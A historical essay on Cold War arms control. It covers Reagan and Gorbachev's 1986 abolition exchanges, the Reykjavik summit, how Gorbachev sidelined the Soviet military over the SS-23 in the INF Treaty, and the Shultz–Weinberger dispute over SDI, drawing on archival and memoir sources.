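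Reagan met his advisers on 3 February, and his diary entry for that day gives a warmer account than the official minutes do. He wrote that he had refused to call the plan a publicity stunt and wanted to tell the Soviets that "we share their overall goals". According to the minutes, the National Security Planning Group's *Arms Control Responding to Gorbachev* (1986), he wanted to make the Soviets reveal that they were "not really serious" about reductions. The National Security Archive suggests that he took a harder line in the meeting for the sceptics' benefit. That is possible, but he also wrote in the diary that if the plan was a stunt, the Soviets would reveal that themselves. Reagan could have wanted abolition and still have doubted that Gorbachev did.

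The minutes also record that Reagan refused to give up SDI, though he admitted that nobody could guarantee it would work. He imagined an international body, perhaps the United Nations, using it against anyone who threatened a nuclear attack. Reagan saw missile defence as part of how the world would abolish nuclear weapons, but the Soviet plan required him to abandon it first.

The allies were mostly hostile to the proposal. Nitze visited the European governments, while another adviser, Edward Rowny, went to Asia. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wrote to Reagan that it was "dangerous" and that a world without nuclear weapons would favour the East. Japan worried that a deal limited to Europe would leave SS-20s in Asia. The main exception was Helmut Kohl's West German government, which supported both total elimination and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

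Reagan (1986) replied on 22 February with the almost eight-page *Letter from Reagan to Gorbachev*. He reminded Gorbachev that he had himself advocated abolition since a speech to the Japanese parliament in 1983. He called the Soviet proposals "significant and positive", but his only new offer was on intermediate-range missiles, which he wanted both sides to eliminate worldwide by the end of 1989. At the same time, the White House told its negotiators in Geneva to reject any talks on the plan's later stages as premature. Gorbachev always believed that the West had dismissed his plan as propaganda. He was wrong about Reagan, but his belief was reasonable, because Washington would not negotiate on most of the plan.

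### What the two sides brought to Reykjavik

With the Geneva talks barely moving, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in September and suggested "a quick one-on-one meeting", perhaps in Iceland or London. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* reconstructs the preparations using Chernyaev's memoirs and the Kataev papers. Akhromeyev, Kornienko and the diplomat Yulii Vorontsov drafted the instructions. Gorbachev hoped to stun Reagan, but the day before the Politburo met to discuss the instructions, Chernyaev told him they were not bold enough to do so.

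Chernyaev advised Gorbachev to open with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons instead of nuclear tests and space. He wanted him to offer to eliminate all medium-range missiles in Europe and to leave British and French forces aside. He also suggested linking the ABM Treaty to a test ban at first, because "if there are no tests, there will be no SDI". Soviet experts were worried about weapons that included a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which American engineers could not develop without underground tests. Gorbachev rejected the draft by Akhromeyev's group as too timid and took most of Chernyaev's advice, though he still tied the reductions to limits on SDI. Two of the people he overruled that October had helped write the General Staff's boldest proposal, which he had adopted in January.

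The Americans prepared much less. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*, Shultz assured Reagan on 2 October that the Soviets were talking from "our script". Reagan brought no new initiatives.

The leaders met on 11 and 12 October. The table takes their positions from the National Security Archive's summaries of the sessions and from Savranskaya and Blanton's account.

| Subject | Soviet position | American position | Result |
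| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic weapons | Halve them, with a limit of 6,400 to 6,800 warheads | Halve ballistic missiles, with a limit of 4,500 warheads | Experts agreed on halving |
| Intermediate-range missiles | None in Europe; British and French forces left out; cuts or even elimination in Asia | Proportional cuts in Europe and Asia, with up to 100 warheads in Asia | Close to agreement, but tied to SDI |
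| Missile defence | Ten years' observance of the ABM Treaty, with SDI research only in laboratories | Testing outside the laboratory; an offer to share the technology | No agreement |
| All nuclear weapons | Gorbachev: "We can do it" | Reagan suggests eliminating them | Lost with the rest |

Akhromeyev and Nitze led the experts, who worked through the night of 11 October. On the second morning Gorbachev complained that Reagan was retreating from his own zero option. Reagan suggested an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which Gorbachev refused because he wanted SDI settled at the same time. By the afternoon the two men were talking about abolishing all nuclear weapons. Zubok writes that Reagan proposed this without consulting Shultz, the Pentagon or the allies.

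Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether the United States could test SDI outside the laboratory. Reagan thought that restricting tests to laboratories would kill the programme, and he repeatedly offered to share SDI. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the Americans would not even share automated dairy equipment. When Reagan made a personal plea, Gorbachev replied that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed. The meeting ended without an agreement.

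### The price of SDI

In retrospect Gorbachev probably had the easier concession to make. According to the forecast in a Soviet briefing paper that Holloway published, full-scale deployment of space-based defences would not come until after 2010, a decade after the abolition plan was supposed to finish. Reagan would have given up more, because the same forecast included American demonstration tests of prototype weapons by 1990. But Shultz had told the February meeting that no SDI deployment would take place during the first phase of reductions, so a limited delay might have restricted the Americans less than Reagan feared.

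Gorbachev may not have been free to make that concession. Holloway thinks he probably could not go beyond his negotiating points, because the Politburo had approved them in a resolution. According to Chervov, the defence ministry had accepted the zero option only as part of a package with strategic and space weapons. Chervov's account supports Lazzari's suggestion of a bargain with the ministry, and gives another reason to doubt that the January plan had constrained the generals much.

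Reagan's commitment also had limits. HuffPost's *Did Reagan Favor Abolishing Nuclear Weapons?* reports that immediately after the summit he endorsed a paper by Poindexter on why the United States could not commit to abolition within ten years. He may have wanted a world without nuclear weapons as a distant goal and agreed to a deadline only in the excitement of the last session.

Abolition went no further, but parts of the plan's first stage survived. The two sides kept the aim of halving their strategic weapons, and the limit of 6,000 in Gorbachev's letter reappeared in START, with different counting rules. On intermediate-range missiles, Moscow had given up its demand to count British and French weapons. The INF Treaty then went further than the January plan, whose first stage called for eliminating intermediate-range missiles only in Europe. None of this could become a treaty while Gorbachev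 insisted on the package.

The two leaders' conviction explains why they discussed abolition at all when most of their advisers thought it impractical or dangerous, but it was not strong enough to produce an agreement, since both men put SDI first. Gorbachev's rejection of the draft instructions before the summit is better evidence that he himself mattered. He and Akhromeyev's group faced the same Soviet economy and American programme in the same week, yet he chose to offer much more than they had drafted. However, he told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race. The comparison therefore shows that a different leader might have made a smaller offer, but it cannot separate Gorbachev's wish for a nuclear-free world from his fear of what the competition would cost.

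## How the Soviet military was sidelined over the INF Treaty

At Reykjavik Gorbachev held to the package, which was the defence ministry's condition for accepting the zero option. By the following April he had dropped the package and agreed to destroy a new Soviet missile, the SS-23, which his generals thought the treaty should not cover. It is not obvious how he could do this, because the General Staff supplied most of the expertise behind Soviet arms control positions and had written the 1986 abolition plan. How he did it affects how much of the treaty historians can credit to his beliefs, since a concession he had to push past his own experts is better evidence of those beliefs than one they recommended.

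### The Five and the Big Five

In 1969 the Politburo set up a commission, the Big Five, to supervise arms talks with the United States. Its working body was called the Five. Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), who took part in this system from its beginning until the Soviet Union dissolved, describe it in *The Big Five*. According to Porfirenko, 30 to 40 people attended the Five's meetings. The directives they prepared for Soviet delegations went first to the ministers and party secretaries on the Big Five and then to the Politburo.

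CNA (2024), an American research organisation, cites the two bodies as an example of a process that included every interested ministry. But it finds that the Russian military's influence on arms control varies with its ability to monopolise information and keep civilians out. The Soviet military was good at both. In October 1987, less than eight weeks before the signing, the Five still had to discuss giving Soviet negotiators the data on Soviet missiles that the treaty would list.

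Kataev told the BDM interviewers that the defence minister and the Central Committee secretaries for defence and the arms industry had decided to deploy the SS-20 without expert advice, under heavy pressure from the design bureaus and factories. Soldiers did not necessarily see the defence minister as one of their own. When Dmitry Ustinov, who had spent his career managing the arms industry, took the post in 1976, General Makhmut Gareev thought the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

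Gorbachev kept this machinery but changed the people around it. Savranskaya and Blanton emphasise his power of appointment, which he used to bring Yakovlev, Shevardnadze and Chernyaev into positions where they could turn their ideas into policy. Lev Zaikov, a party official and Politburo member, chaired the meetings on arms control. He had a background in the arms industry and was not hostile to the military, but the generals now had to make their case to a civilian who answered to Gorbachev. They kept their expertise and their place in the meetings, but could no longer be sure that the important decisions would be made there.

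### Untying the package

In the first week of February 1987, a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy association, visited Moscow. It included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. Marshal Akhromeyev told them that the Soviet Union was willing to move ahead only on the basis of the package, and that he doubted there would be any progress in Reagan's last two years. The visitors replied that the package was the obstacle and that the two sides should negotiate on each subject separately.

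Yakovlev met the same group and reached the opposite conclusion to Akhromeyev. His memorandum to Gorbachev of 25 February began as an analysis of their visit and became the best written argument for a separate INF agreement. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was in office, he had to sign one on intermediate-range missiles as soon as possible.

Sakharov, the dissident physicist, had similarly called for quick progress on arms control earlier that month, even if it meant negotiating on the INF missiles alone. He was speaking at the international forum on nuclear disarmament, soon after his return from exile. The writer Frances FitzGerald credits his speech with "breaking the spell" of the package. Savranskaya and Blanton disagree, because Gorbachev's internal papers point to other people. They are probably right, since Gorbachev had told the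 Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" as early as March 1986 and hardly needed Sakharov to give him the idea. He took almost a year to follow his own advice because separating the INF missiles from the package meant making a concession for nothing definite in return.

Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for most of the Cold War, formally proposed untying the package on 26 February. The National Security Archive suspects that the leaders had already settled the matter in the Walnut Room. If so, Gromyko was a clever choice, since conservatives would have found it awkward to call him soft on the Americans. General Anatoly Gribkov later told Savranskaya that the military saw the decision as giving in to Reagan, but that at first nobody wanted to oppose the General Secretary openly.

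The February decision is therefore a poor example of Gorbachev shutting the military out. Sokolov, the defence minister, was present and agreed. Akhromeyev had defended the package three weeks earlier, but there is no sign that he fought for it after Gorbachev had made up his mind.

### The inspection offer

In late March the Soviets endorsed inspections "anytime anywhere". Savranskaya and Blanton give two versions of this. In one, the Soviets announced a radical proposal that went well beyond what Washington wanted. In the other, they surprised the Americans by accepting an existing proposal. Time's *Now Super Zero*, written that spring, at least partly supports the second version. It calls Gorbachev "the man who keeps saying yes" and describes him as agreeing in principle to on-site inspection.

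For decades Soviet negotiators had refused American requests for inspections, but Gorbachev now offered Shultz a more thorough system than the United States was ready to accept. The final treaty did not let inspectors go "anywhere", only to sites that each side had declared. In the *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, issued in December and published by the Los Angeles Times, Reagan and Gorbachev called the treaty historic for its verification as well as for the missiles it eliminated.

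Inspection was only a partial defeat for the officers. Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had resisted it at first, but by the Washington summit he was asking for more openness than the Pentagon would allow. When he offered to let American inspectors count the bombs on each Soviet bomber as part of START, Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

### The April talks

The SS-23, which the Soviets called the Oka, was a mobile missile that the army had only recently begun to deploy. Its designers and the officers who operated it were proud of it. The treaty was to cover missiles with a range of at least 500 km, and the Soviet Union had tested the Oka to 400 km, so on that basis it was exempt.

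Two events that spring seem to have made Gorbachev more willing to make concessions on Soviet weapons in Europe. On 30 March Margaret Thatcher explained to him that the size of the Soviet forces and memories of the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 frightened Western Europeans. He was struck by this and repeated it to the Politburo several times. Then on 10 April he visited Prague, where he had to think about the future of the Soviet troops stationed there. That day he proposed freezing and then reducing the number of shorter-range missiles.

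Shultz arrived in Moscow on 13 April and wanted much more than a freeze. He insisted on equality, meaning that the United States, which then had no shorter-range missiles, could build as many as the Soviet Union kept. If Moscow refused to count the SS-23, he said, Washington would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Shevardnadze agreed in principle that day to include the shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed it on 14 April. Shultz answered "I'm weeping for you" when Gorbachev complained, as he did repeatedly, that the Americans were extracting concessions and not treating his country as a great power.

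Akhromeyev usually attended meetings on the INF missiles but missed the first part of this one. The Soviet transcript shows Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador, in that part of the meeting. Akhromeyev came in after the break, and nobody mentioned shorter-range missiles from then on. The next day's press reports gave the impression that he had been there throughout and had therefore approved the concession.

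Shevardnadze used the same impression to defend himself in his memoirs, suggesting that his critics ask Akhromeyev about the SS-23, since the marshal had sat next to Gorbachev during the negotiations on it. The transcripts show that this is wrong. They cannot show whether Gorbachev left Akhromeyev out on purpose, as he and Georgii Kornienko claim in their joint memoir. But Akhromeyev and Sokolov were both on record as strongly against the concession, so an oversight is hard to believe.

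Akhromeyev did join them for START. According to the State Department's *191. Editorial Note*, Shultz had proposed limits on 13 April of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side, with no more than 1,500 of the warheads on heavy missiles such as the SS-18 and no more than 1,650 on all land-based intercontinental missiles. A Soviet leader needed the General Staff to judge those limits, but needed it much less to accept the INF offer of zero. The simplicity of that offer probably made it easier for three civilians to settle it between themselves.

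Gorbachev also kept the concession from the Politburo, or at least out of its records, until 9 July. Savranskaya and Blanton write that he announced it after the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had decided to give up his country's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which carried American-controlled warheads. However, the National Security Archive dates Kohl's offer to 26 August. If that date is right, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the concession would strike a blow at the German missiles about seven weeks before Kohl offered to give them up, when he could not yet be sure of the result. He made the new position public later in July, in written answers to an Indonesian newspaper, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles*. The Soviet Union would now scrap both classes of missile in Asia as well as Europe, and he no longer asked the United States to remove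 its nuclear weapons from Japan, South Korea and the Philippines in return.

### Sokolov, Rust and Yazov

This time Sokolov spoke up. In the Central Committee building, he called the SS-23 decision a "state crime" and compared it to the damage Khrushchev had done to the navy and air force.

On 28 May Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a single-engine Cessna through hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to remove several senior officers who opposed new thinking. Within days he replaced Sokolov with Dmitri Yazov, whom Savranskaya and Blanton describe as more loyal and less ambitious.

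Rust's flight came three months after Gorbachev untied the package and six weeks after he gave up the SS-23, so Sokolov's removal can at most have helped Gorbachev keep to concessions he had already made. It is also unclear how far the treaty was the reason for the removal. A minister whose air defences had let a small plane reach the Kremlin might have lost his job under any leader, and the Los Angeles Times' *Politburo Shake-up, Policy Moves Bolster Gorbachev* gave the flight as the cause when it reported Sokolov's retirement that June.

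Perhaps more importantly, the same report says that Yazov took over Sokolov's place as a candidate member of the Politburo, which let him speak but not vote. Ustinov had been a full member, but Sokolov was not, so the armed forces had no vote when the Politburo untied the package, and they did not gain one when Yazov became minister.

Officers kept trying to reopen the SS-23 question through the summer and autumn. Akhromeyev wrote that the leadership blocked every attempt and threatened party discipline against officers on the negotiating team who criticised the decision at party meetings. Senior officers were party members, and a reprimand could ruin a career. In his account, the military gave way only a week before the Washington summit. Kornienko told Savranskaya that it took about six months of pressure and that some people never signed the agreement. The two accounts differ by a few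 weeks, but both put the military's formal consent long after Gorbachev's promise to Shultz.

### How far the Oka could fly

The officers' complaint depends on the missile's range. If the SS-23 could fly only 400 km, Gorbachev had given away a weapon the treaty did not cover. A document in the Kataev papers makes that range much less certain.

On 16 October 1987 Zaikov chaired a meeting of the Five that dealt only with the INF Treaty. Akhromeyev presented an item on whether to tell the Americans the Oka's actual range. The reference sheet attached to the agenda put that range at up to 600 km, with a modification called the Oka-U. Its drafters recommended keeping this from the Americans and insisting on 400 km. Since Gorbachev had already given up the missile, they also suggested reducing the lower limit of the treaty's shorter-range category from 500 to 400 km. The treaty would then have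 covered the planned American successor to the Lance, a short-range missile that NATO kept in Western Europe.

Savranskaya and Blanton say that the SS-23's developers and a small circle of senior officers knew it could fly farther than its tests had shown. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, still treats it as a missile with a range of less than 500 km that should have been exempt, and says only that upgrades could have extended its range. The document does not make clear whether the missiles already in service could reach 600 km or whether engineers would have had to modify them first. The difference would have mattered little to Shultz, because American inspectors could count missiles but could not tell from the outside how far one would fly, and a mobile missile that could be modified to exceed the limit would have caused continuing suspicion.

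It is not known whether Gorbachev had heard the higher figure by April. If he had, he was conceding a missile that arguably belonged in the treaty. If he hadn't, the military had kept from him a fact that weakened its case. The memoirs' claim that he went behind the officers' backs is correct, but their claim that the missile was plainly exempt is less convincing.

Some Soviet participants, including Kataev and Nikolai Detinov, later said that Moscow had traded the SS-23 for an American promise not to replace the Lance. Chekov finds little to support this. In May 1989 Gorbachev complained to the new secretary of state, James Baker, that Washington was going ahead with the replacement. Baker turned to Rozanne Ridgway, a diplomat who had been at the 1987 talks, and she said the two sides had counted the SS-23 as a missile with a range of more than 500 km and had not discussed the Lance. The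 planned replacement had a range of 450 km, so the October proposal would have banned it. That proposal was not adopted, so Gorbachev had no written commitment to cite. The United States cancelled the missile in May 1990, but Chekov attributes this to the upheaval in Eastern Europe.

### What the treaty destroyed

The counts show how much the April concession added to the imbalance.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States | Difference |
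| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 | 212 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 | 788 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 | 1,000 |

Nearly four-fifths of the difference between the numbers of Soviet and American missiles destroyed came from the shorter-range missiles. Without them, the Soviet Union would have destroyed about 1.3 missiles for every American one instead of 2.2. The SS-23 accounted for 239 missiles, or 13 per cent of the Soviet total, so it mattered to the military more for its quality than its numbers.

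The Soviet Union also gave up fewer ready-to-fire missiles than the totals suggest, because it kept large reserves to deploy before or during a war. Chekov counts 1,169 Soviet missiles in storage and 404 American ones, which would explain about three-quarters of the difference between the two countries' totals.

### Whether the treaty needed a weaker military

These events give some support to the view that the INF Treaty was possible only because power in Moscow had shifted from the soldiers to the politicians. The military had at first objected even to trading the SS-20s for the Pershing IIs, and in February 1987 Akhromeyev was still insisting on the package. If the General Staff had held a veto and used it, there would probably have been no INF Treaty in 1987.

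But much of the military wanted the treaty's central bargain. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev's supporters in the armed forces saw the Pershing II as the weapon most likely to turn a local conflict into a general nuclear war, and backed the treaty because it eliminated the missile. Akhromeyev and General Chervov condemned the inclusion of the SS-23 but supported the agreement as a whole.

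The Soviet military feared the Pershing II partly because it overestimated the missile's range. It put the range at 2,500 km, enough to hit almost any target in the European part of the Soviet Union, and Chervov claimed that the missile could pick out individual buildings inside the Kremlin. The real range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the missile's bases in southern West Germany. The Americans published this figure in the early 1980s, but Soviet officials apparently did not believe it. The missile had also failed or developed faults in half of its 18 test launches.

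Chekov thinks Gorbachev accepted the INF Treaty's unequal terms mainly for political rather than military reasons. The armed forces were already dealing with the Pershing II. They had modernised a radar to detect the missile two to three minutes after launch, made their command system harder to knock out, and moved shorter-range Soviet missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The officers could have continued this way, but Gorbachev could not, because he wanted to end the arms race and had rejected deterrence as a basis for security.

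Crisis fear and Gorbachev's new thinking are compatible explanations of the INF Treaty. Officers who feared the Pershing II had a reason to accept a treaty that removed it, but they also had other ways of coping with the missile and would have demanded more in return if the decision had been theirs. Gorbachev conceded more than they thought necessary.

Gorbachev did not need much new power to sideline the military. In February he relied on the General Secretary's ordinary authority, and the defence minister went along. In April he and two colleagues made a decision about missiles without expert advice, roughly as Ustinov and a few others had done when they decided to deploy the SS-20. The Soviet system had long allowed a handful of people to commit the country. The difference in 1987 was who those people were, which suggests that the leaders' convictions explain the outcome better than any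 general weakening of the military does.

Gorbachev might have been able to get a treaty without excluding Akhromeyev, who would probably have agreed to eliminate the intermediate-range missiles if the SS-23 was either left out or exchanged for an American promise about the Lance. Shultz would have resisted, and his threat to match the SS-23 was credible. In June the Pentagon proposed converting Pershing IIs into a shorter-range version and giving them to the West Germans. The negotiations would have taken longer, and Yakovlev had warned that time was short. Still, both governments wanted a treaty, and the SS-23 seems too minor an issue to have prevented one.

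The way Gorbachev sidelined the military caused resentment in the part of the General Staff he most needed. On 29 December, three weeks after the signing, the party members of Chervov's treaty department met to air their complaints. In February 1988, Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov, Dobrynin and the KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov signed a report to Gorbachev that was positive about the treaty overall. But they acknowledged that the Soviet side had made significant concessions and that the ministries had communicated badly, and they noted that Akhromeyev had spoken to the officers himself. Akhromeyev kept working for Gorbachev's arms control policy until the troop cuts of December 1988, when he left his post.

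## Shultz, Weinberger and Reagan's second term

Gorbachev's concessions would have produced no treaty if Washington had refused them. Refusal was quite possible in Reagan's first year, because many of his officials distrusted arms control. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that by November 1981 the administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had led the opposition to President Carter's arms control policy. Reagan was one of the 32. Yet that same month he proposed the zero option, which the INF Treaty eventually followed closely. Washington therefore had less to change on intermediate-range missiles than Moscow did. The harder dispute, between Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, was about SDI.

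### Why Washington proposed zero

In early 1981 the administration disagreed about whether to negotiate over the missiles. Wittner writes in a separate article that the State Department wanted early talks, while Weinberger complained about European "moaning and groaning". By the middle of the year, officials accepted that they had to look serious about negotiating, or allied governments might refuse to take the American missiles.

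Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, took up a European idea and made it stricter by extending it to the SS-20s in Asia. Alexander Haig, Shultz's predecessor, wanted to let both sides keep equal, smaller forces. Time reported that Perle won after months of argument, partly because Reagan liked the simplicity of zero. The CIA briefing memo *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), written eight days before Reagan's announcement, still listed the zero proposal as an open question.

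Participants disagree about whether the administration expected Moscow to refuse. Thomas Graham, an arms control official at the time, claimed that it chose the zero option to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed". Perle remembered struggling to persuade Weinberger, who wanted the missiles deployed and "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". If Perle is right, at least one senior official thought acceptance was possible. But Moscow had accepted by the time Perle said this, and he had a reason to present his proposal as sincere.

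Margaret Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that she had always disliked the zero option and went along with it hoping the Soviets would never accept. The heading of Weinberger's note of a December 1981 meeting with her describes her as "absolutely delighted" with it. She may still have been delighted with an offer she expected Moscow to turn down. Reagan could support it because he wanted Moscow to accept. The proposal probably survived the arguments of 1981 because its supporters did not have to agree on whether Moscow should accept it.

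### What the two secretaries wanted

Shultz took office in the summer of 1982. The historian Stephan Kieninger describes how Shultz abandoned "linkage", the practice of making progress on one issue depend on Soviet behaviour everywhere else. Shultz preferred to solve small problems first because he believed this would make large ones easier. In February 1983 he took the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to the White House for a two-hour private talk with Reagan. Kieninger calls this a turning point, but that seems to overstate its importance, since the missile talks collapsed nine months later.

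Weinberger thought Moscow would negotiate seriously only under pressure. *Time* later compared arguing with him to quarrelling with a tape recorder, because he calmly repeated the same points in nearly the same words.

| Subject | Shultz | Weinberger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Deploy them, but consider limits above zero | Deploy them unless Moscow accepts zero |
| SDI | No deployment decision until the later stages of the system are clear | Plan now for a first stage, perhaps in 1993 or 1994 |
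| ABM Treaty | Adopt the broad reading after winning over Congress; explore a deal with Moscow on tests | Adopt the broad reading at once; no deal on tests |
| Dealing with Moscow | Frequent contact, even in a crisis | Build up American strength and avoid new limits |

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty had added a statement about future devices based on "other physical principles", which could include lasers. Everyone in Washington agreed that the United States could not deploy such devices without Soviet consent. The restrictive reading allowed it to test them only at fixed sites on land, while the broad reading allowed tests anywhere, including in space. The United States had defended the restrictive reading until 1985. That October Reagan declared the broad one "fully justified", but he kept SDI within the limits of the restrictive reading for the time being.

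Weinberger made his best argument, a practical one, to Reagan and his senior advisers on 3 February 1987. Under the restrictive reading, he said, engineers had to plan their interceptor tests to miss. He called this "a silly way to test" (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Meeting*, 1987). No later president could sensibly decide to deploy a defence that nobody had tested as a whole. In *Letter From the Assistant Secretary of State for Politico-Military Affairs (Holmes)*, Holmes told Shultz that Weinberger's staff also thought an early decision was the best way to make sure the programme survived.

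But Weinberger had done little to document the harm caused by waiting. In 1985 Reagan had ordered him to report every quarter on how the restrictive reading was hampering SDI, but the National Security Council (NSC) staff noted in 1987 that no report had arrived. Nitze (1987), in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, recorded General James Abrahamson, the head of the SDI programme, admitting that the first stage would not be very effective.

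Shultz argued that Congress controlled SDI's funding. The Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972 that the restrictive reading of the ABM Treaty applied, and most members of Congress still accepted it. If Reagan announced a new reading, they could cut the programme's funding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had also told Shultz that leaving the treaty would help Moscow more than Washington, since Moscow already had a small defence system it could expand. Shultz's case for waiting was the better one, because it held even if Weinberger was right about the technology.

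### The contest for Reagan's ear

Shultz and Weinberger had fought over diplomacy as well. In The Foreign Service Journal (2016), Shultz recalled that Weinberger opposed the Geneva summit of November 1985 and "tried to sabotage it". Shultz was recalling a rival after 30 years, but records from 1986 and 1987 show that the Pentagon did try to get decisions without him. On 17 December 1986 Weinberger briefed Reagan on deploying SDI in stages, and Shultz later said he had not known about it. According to a document published by the Office of the Historian, State Department officials pieced together what Weinberger had recommended from a newspaper column and sources inside the SDI organisation.

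Reagan's instincts were closer to Weinberger's. When Shultz left the meeting of 3 February for a hearing in Congress, Reagan asked, "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" Frank Carlucci, his new national security adviser, and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, warned him that Congress would retaliate. The same day, Shultz told a Senate committee that nobody could or should decide on early deployment of SDI that year. Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, had just told reporters that Reagan seemed to support Weinberger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Disputes Weinberger on Deploying SDI* (1987).

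The next day Shultz hand-delivered his reply to the White House, the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*. He accepted that SDI would eventually need the broad reading, and presented delay as a chance to "lock in" support for the programme. He also wanted to prepare for an agreement with Moscow on which tests to prohibit. Four years earlier, when he heard of SDI two days before Reagan's speech, he had argued fiercely against it. By 1987 he had probably learned that Reagan would consider a negotiation only if it seemed to protect the programme.

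At a later meeting, before Shultz's April trip to Moscow, Reagan gave him the delay he wanted, agreeing to keep to the restrictive reading until 1 January 1988 as part of a possible bargain with Congress. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* also record Weinberger insisting that American negotiators could discuss limits on testing but not move towards any. Max Kampelman, who led the American delegation in Geneva, agreed, and Weinberger kept SDI free of new limits.

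The delay may have helped the INF Treaty. The Politburo voted to separate the missiles from SDI on 26 February, about three weeks after Reagan had suggested going ahead without Congress. The NSC staff had warned him that a change might lead Moscow to slow the Geneva talks. An American announcement that month would have given Soviet officials who wanted to keep the package a good argument, though Gorbachev might have dropped the package anyway.

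### Iran–Contra and the new officials

In November 1986 Americans learned that Reagan's officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. The scandal forced several resignations over the next few months, and other officials left later in 1987. The dates of these personnel changes come from *Persons*, the Office of the Historian's list of people who appear in its documents.

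| Date | Change in Washington | State of the INF negotiations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 November 1986 | John Poindexter leaves as national security adviser; Carlucci succeeds him in December | Six weeks after Reykjavik |
| 27 February 1987 | Howard Baker replaces Donald Regan as White House chief of staff | One day before Gorbachev offers a separate agreement |
| 8 May 1987 | Perle leaves the Pentagon | Three weeks after Gorbachev gives up the SS-23 |
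| 23 November 1987 | Weinberger leaves; Carlucci becomes defence secretary and Colin Powell national security adviser | 15 days before the signing |
| 13 December 1987 | Adelman leaves | Five days after the signing |

Weinberger left much too late for his departure to explain the INF Treaty, and Perle left after Gorbachev had made his largest concessions, so their departures do not show that a victory of moderates over hardliners made the treaty possible. The departures of Poindexter and Regan are a better test of whether personnel mattered, because they resulted from the scandal rather than from a dispute over arms control. But Gorbachev changed the Soviet position the day after Regan left, so historians cannot easily separate the effect of new officials in Washington from the effect of a new offer from Moscow.

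To show that the new officials mattered, a historian would have to find an American concession that the treaty needed and that their predecessors had blocked. Perle suggested one possibility in a 1988 interview with GBH, a public broadcaster. He said that the United States had made a "foolish mistake" at Reykjavik by letting Moscow keep some missiles in Asia, and had to lower its standards on verification to undo it. His account is hard to reconcile with the Soviet inspection offer of March 1987, which was more thorough than the Americans wanted. Perle also remembered Gorbachev dropping his demand about SDI six weeks after Reykjavik, but it took about 20 weeks.

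Reagan himself had been protecting SDI all along, so Weinberger's departure did not remove the main obstacle to limits on it. Just after the Washington summit of December 1987, Reagan said that his understanding with Gorbachev had resolved the SDI question and that the United States would deploy the system once it was successfully developed. Shultz was much less optimistic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan, Shultz Debate Summit Results* (1987). In February 1988 Reagan was still urging his advisers to "go for the gold" on START, but he left office without a treaty.

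The scandal's effect on Reagan is harder to judge. It weakened him in Washington, but it also made a diplomatic success more valuable to him. James Graham Wilson, who edited the relevant volume of official documents, writes in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (2025) that he does not know whether Iran–Contra made it harder for Reagan to overrule his sceptical generals. The changes of 1987 gave Reagan officials who would run an orderly process but did not share his wish to abolish nuclear weapons. In April 1987 Carlucci advised him to stop studying how to eliminate all ballistic missiles unless Moscow moved in that direction.

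### Accepting the answer yes

When Gorbachev accepted the zero option, those who had backed it for its propaganda value could not easily abandon it. Shultz recalled that going back on it would have been "political dynamite", because the United States had defended it throughout the European protests. Thatcher's government and West Germany's both objected, although Kohl had supported the idea the year before. Wittner writes that only pressure from Washington overcame their objections. Perle, by contrast, was pleased that the Soviets had given up their missiles in Asia, as his original proposal required.

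The treaty still needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Conservative Caucus, a campaign group, bought full-page advertisements calling it "appeasement". Dole said he did not trust Gorbachev and accused Reagan of "stuffing this treaty down the throats of our allies". In the hearings Senator Jesse Helms, another Republican, accused the administration of misrepresentation. Shultz told Reagan that all the real opposition came from their own party. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988.

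Reagan's reputation probably helped the INF treaty win ratification. Democrats controlled the Senate after the 1986 elections and mostly favoured arms control, so the danger was Republican opposition. A Democratic president who had signed the same treaty might have faced many more opponents, including members of the Committee on the Present Danger who had gone on to serve under Reagan.

### Whether firmness won the treaty

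In March 1988 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared a history of the talks, *Overview of the INF Negotiations*, for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The paper, which Staples circulated that month, gives "US persistence and Alliance solidarity" as the main reasons for success. The agency was writing for senators whose votes the administration needed, but it had some good evidence. Every Soviet proposal between 1981 and 1983 would have kept a large SS-20 force while preventing any American deployment. Once the American missiles began to arrive, Moscow could no longer hope to keep them out without giving anything up, and it could get something in return for scrapping its own missiles.

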